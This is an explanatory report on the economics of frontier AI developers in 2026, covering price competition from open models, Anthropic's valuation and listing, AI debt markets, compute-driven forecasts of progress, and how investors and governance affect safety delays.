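Some customers have already switched to cheaper models. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, spent more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. In June 2026 it announced that it had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which its founder called ten times cheaper, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

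Large companies have similar reasons to move. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. At the prices Citi found, processing them would cost about $66 million a year with a top model and $3 million with the cheapest Chinese ones. AT&T already runs about 40 per cent of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). It fine-tunes the open models on its own data and says they then match or beat closed models on its tasks.

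Infostart also reported that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that connects software to many models, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. This overstates how much business the leaders lost. If the open models cost $0.18 per million tokens and the others $4, that 56 per cent of tokens accounts for only 5 per cent of spending. If the open models cost $1, their share of spending is still only 24 per cent. People also use such gateways because they want to switch between models. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, and a senior engineer at the consultancy PwC had not seen clients use them at scale.

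Cheap models can hold down prices even for customers who don't switch to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper versions of their flagship models in September 2026. Speakers at a conference that month said these releases and open models were helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

The more immediate threat to a leading developer may be another leading developer. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models were weaker than OpenAI's. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Neither training costs nor DeepSeek's prices explain users' different reactions to these models.

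### What are shareholders paying for?

The essay *This is why we can't have nice things* compares a frontier model to a big-budget film, which is very expensive to make, earns a great deal for about a month and is then sold at a discount. By that comparison, AI developers are like film studios that always need another hit. Investors still fund film studios because they are buying a share in all the films a studio will make, and a film that loses money can still help to sell the next one.

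Sevilla and colleagues make a similar case for AI, arguing that a model that never recovers its cost can still help its developer attract customers, learn and raise money. They point to Uber, which accumulated $32.5 billion of losses over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Uber did not have to replace its main product every few months.

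PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. It would also need to have 40 to 50 per cent of that revenue left after paying for the computing used in research and in serving its models. It had 52 per cent left in the second quarter and 42 per cent in the third.

At the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Scaling PitchBook's figures to that valuation gives revenue of roughly $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030, or eight to ten times the third-quarter rate. Investors can pay that price and still expect rivals to match each model within months, as long as the market grows quickly and Anthropic keeps a large share of it. PitchBook thought the company would be worth only $180 billion to $290 billion if less than 35 per cent of revenue were left after computing costs.

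## What would happen if outside capital became scarce?

Shareholders who count on Anthropic's revenue growing eight- to tenfold by 2030 could change their minds at any time, and lenders could refuse the next loan. The effect would depend partly on whether money already limits how much computing developers can get.

### Does money limit computing now?

By August 2026, lenders had put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Epoch AI expected later loans to be larger and cheaper as borrowers built up a record of payments on the first ones.

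*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, partner content published by The Information, takes the opposite view. It draws on a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all rent out AI chips. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, argued that lenders underestimate how long chips last and how many customers want them. These companies need cheap loans to build what they sell, so they have an interest in persuading lenders of this. Their remarks were milder than the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets "will always have money" for projects with investment-grade customers. Fisher thought the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build and customers arrive much faster.

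Both views can be right about different companies. Money was plentiful for a developer with fast-growing sales and a supplier willing to guarantee its rent, and scarcer for smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's forecast about later loans has been half right so far. October's loan for Anthropic's chips was almost twice as large as June's, but the junior lenders wanted more than 10 per cent interest, up from 8.5 per cent.

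### Borrowers who ignore the price

By early October 2026, companies had sold $1.69 trillion of US corporate bonds that year, about 30 per cent more than in the same period of 2025, Vossos reported. Average yields (the annual return a buyer earns at a bond's current price) had risen by about 1.2 percentage points, to 5.97 per cent. In the decade to 2025, bond sales had tended to fall when yields rose.

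Under that older pattern, companies put off selling bonds when borrowing became expensive, so investors had fewer new ones to absorb and yields stopped climbing. If the biggest borrowers keep selling bonds even when borrowing is expensive, yields have to rise until other borrowers drop out or new lenders appear.

A small rise in interest rates won't make a hyperscaler with customers waiting delay buying chips, because it adds little to the payments on a short loan. Suppose a hyperscaler borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. If the interest rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, each instalment rises from $231 million to $237 million, or less than 3 per cent. The same rise adds 12 per cent to the payments on a 30-year loan for a power station. Strategists at the hedge fund Sona Asset Management expected that an extra 0.25 to 0.75 points of interest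 would mostly lead hyperscalers to borrow for shorter periods.

Other companies held back from borrowing. In one October week, US companies sold $11.4 billion of bonds, when dealers had expected at least $25 billion. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had found little evidence that AI was crowding out other borrowers. By November, the Bank thought AI borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates worldwide, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026). But the Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' AI bonds made up only about 8 per cent of investment-grade corporate bond issues. AI was only one cause of the higher yields, because governments were also borrowing more and the standoff between the US and Iran had raised fears of inflation.

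### How strained were markets in autumn 2026?

The strain was worst at the smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 yielded 14.8 per cent in October, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*, and more than 16 per cent in November, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 11 per cent of the insured amount a year, compared with 3 per cent for Oracle and 1.4 per cent for Nvidia. As a rough rule,

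yearly chance of default ≈ yearly cost of insurance ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

If lenders would lose 60 per cent of what they are owed in a default, those prices imply a yearly chance of default of about 18 per cent for CoreWeave, 5 per cent for Oracle and 2 per cent for Nvidia. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

Stronger borrowers could still raise money. Goldman Sachs counted five AI bond sales worth $67 billion in the weeks after 29 October, and forecast that the hyperscalers would borrow $440 billion in 2027, up from $296 billion so far in 2026. Bank of America expected AI borrowing of all kinds to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall by 23 per cent in 2028.

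Stock-market investors were just as selective. In one November week, Nasdaq Composite companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value, some of which they later regained. The fall had causes other than AI's finances. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Business Today reported that investors expected tighter regulation of data centres. Several AI infrastructure companies postponed their listings, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO demand exceeds available shares multiple times*.

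Yet investors ordered more than $615 billion of Anthropic's shares in the same weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*. More than half of the nearly 1,200 institutions that bid got nothing. Orders overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more. Still, capital was clearly not scarce for Anthropic.

On 26 November, the Bank of England warned about how trouble in AI financing could spread. It called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some private credit funds had already become more selective about data centres, and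 the Bank noted that stress at one company can affect financing terms for similar projects.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can spread losses further, because they may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their lenders. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* describes a small-scale example in July, when AI and chip shares fell sharply and some of these investors had to sell. Markets kept working normally, and in November the Bank of England again found only limited effects outside AI and technology shares.

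### Who could carry on if the market closed?

If no developer, cloud company or hyperscaler could sell new shares or bonds for two years, the smaller cloud companies would stop building first, because they borrow for each new site. Projects with signed loans could mostly continue. Developers also order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the computing capacity in use would probably keep growing for a year or more after new funding stopped.

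Hyperscalers would have to build more slowly. Operating cash flow covered 72 per cent of capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, so without savings or outside money they would have had to cut that spending by 28 per cent. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies a cut of only 14 per cent, which would leave the hyperscalers spending about $1 trillion, still more than in 2026. Oracle would have to cut by 43 per cent, based on its figures for the year to May. These estimates assume that operating cash flow does not fall, but some of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI.

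Anthropic could last for years without new outside capital. It had about $249 billion after its listing, and its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed*. If revenue stayed there and costs other than computing didn't rise, its cash would cover its existing contracts past the end of 2030. A fall in sales would be more dangerous than a loss of outside capital, but the two could easily happen at the same time, since customers that depend on investors would run short of money too.

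Cutting research would save Anthropic little cash. About 80 per cent of the commitments in its September draft prospectus either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, CNA reported. Anthropic could stop buying short-term computing and end the SpaceX contract, then use its research chips to serve paying customers if enough of them were waiting.

OpenAI, still unlisted, would probably have to cut research sooner. If it had to live on revenue at its September rate, it would need to cut at least $10 billion from its planned $50 billion computing bill for 2026, even before paying staff. Most of the cut would fall on research, because serving customers brings in the revenue. If research takes 47 per cent of the bill, as it did in 2025, OpenAI would lose more than two-fifths of its research computing. Savings from earlier funding rounds would soften the cuts. OpenAI also expected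 annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would cover the 2026 bill but not another tripling of it.

Among followers, the timing of the last funding round would matter most. DeepSeek had just raised about $23 billion and was losing very little, so it could keep training for years if it scaled back its expansion. Moonshot would lose the listing it was considering for early 2027. Both would benefit if the leaders released fewer new models, because matching an existing model would keep getting cheaper.

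| Developer | Money left if markets closed | Likely first cut |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler (Alphabet) | About $42 billion of operating cash flow a quarter, plus savings | New data centres |
| Listed developer (Anthropic) | About $249 billion, plus sales | Short-term computing and the SpaceX contract |
| Unlisted developer (OpenAI) | Sales, plus what remains of earlier rounds | Research computing |
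| Follower (DeepSeek) | Most of $23 billion | Expansion |

### How much would slower computing delay AI?

The November 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues gives an estimate. Its measure of ability is the "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while research computing also grew at a steady rate. The model has two equations:

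Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing used for experiments. F is a function that turns effective training compute into ability. A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. After a while, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of E. If C and E grow together, then

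future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the doubling time rises from seven months to 14. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

The researchers applied this to OpenAI's own spending projection, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would happen after compute growth slows. OpenAI planned this slowdown. A loss of outside capital would probably slow compute growth earlier, and so delay nearer milestones too.

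The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that ability rose steadily with compute but levelled off slightly at the highest levels. In an appendix, they show that if returns to compute do diminish, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The main model also assumes that computing is the only thing that limits research on algorithms. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself ever faster without more chips. Another appendix relaxes the assumption by adding researchers:

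growth of time horizon ≈ 0.454 × [g + 0.95 × (0.33g + 0.67h)]

Here g is the growth rate of computing and h is the growth rate of the research workforce, both expressed as natural logarithms. The weights come from estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year. With these estimates, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

If growth in computing slowed from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the formula implies that the research workforce would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year for better algorithms to maintain the old pace of progress. No company can hire that fast, but a company might be able to add AI agents that fast, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to its use of AI in research.

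But agents also need chips. The world's capacity to run them recently grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing grew 2.6-fold, so better methods and other improvements accounted for a factor of about 1.8. If computing grew 2-fold, the number of agents could grow about 3.5-fold. Even if they could do everything human researchers do, progress would run at about 80 per cent of the old pace. On these numbers, better algorithms could make up more than half of the loss, but not all of it. A developer could do better by moving chips from customers to research, but it would lose sales revenue when it could not replace the money.

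### Can investors slow development on purpose?

Some investors may want AI to develop more slowly because they fear its risks. At Anthropic, they can't force a slowdown by voting, because the founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote. A trust with five financially disinterested trustees elects most of the board, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders lose control only if their number stays below three for 90 days and another 450 days then pass.

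The same rules stop shareholders from voting down a delay that the founders want. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests with the public good, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) explains. That should make a costly safety decision easier to defend in court.

One investor's refusal to buy has little effect when others are waiting. Anthropic received $615 billion of orders for $93.5 billion of shares, so if the orders were genuine, it could have lost about 85 per cent of that demand and still sold every share.

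Lenders have more influence because they can write conditions into a contract. The known conditions mostly reward speed. For example, the interest on Anthropic's convertible notes to Broadcom depends on Anthropic's revenue, so a safety delay that hurt sales could raise its borrowing costs. UA.News reports that Google and AMD tie part of their funding to lease obligations or to getting their equipment running. A lender could instead require an outside safety test before each payment, but a developer with other offers could turn down that loan.

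Disclosure duties give investors information but no control over the company. Anthropic's prospectus warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, and people bought the shares anyway. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that approved disclosures also protect the company by limiting its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. OpenAI is unlisted, so it has to tell the public much less.

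Anthropic's managers decided to delay a training run. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Smaller-scale research continued, and dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

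Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original start date or can check the new one. But it points out that the October prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the essay accepts that Anthropic moved something, so a duty meant to protect investors made a safety claim more believable in this case.

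Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, though index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The delay probably cost little money, since Anthropic could use the chips for other research or for customers. A developer that needed to raise money that winter would have taken a bigger risk by delaying, because investors might have seen a late model as a sign of trouble.
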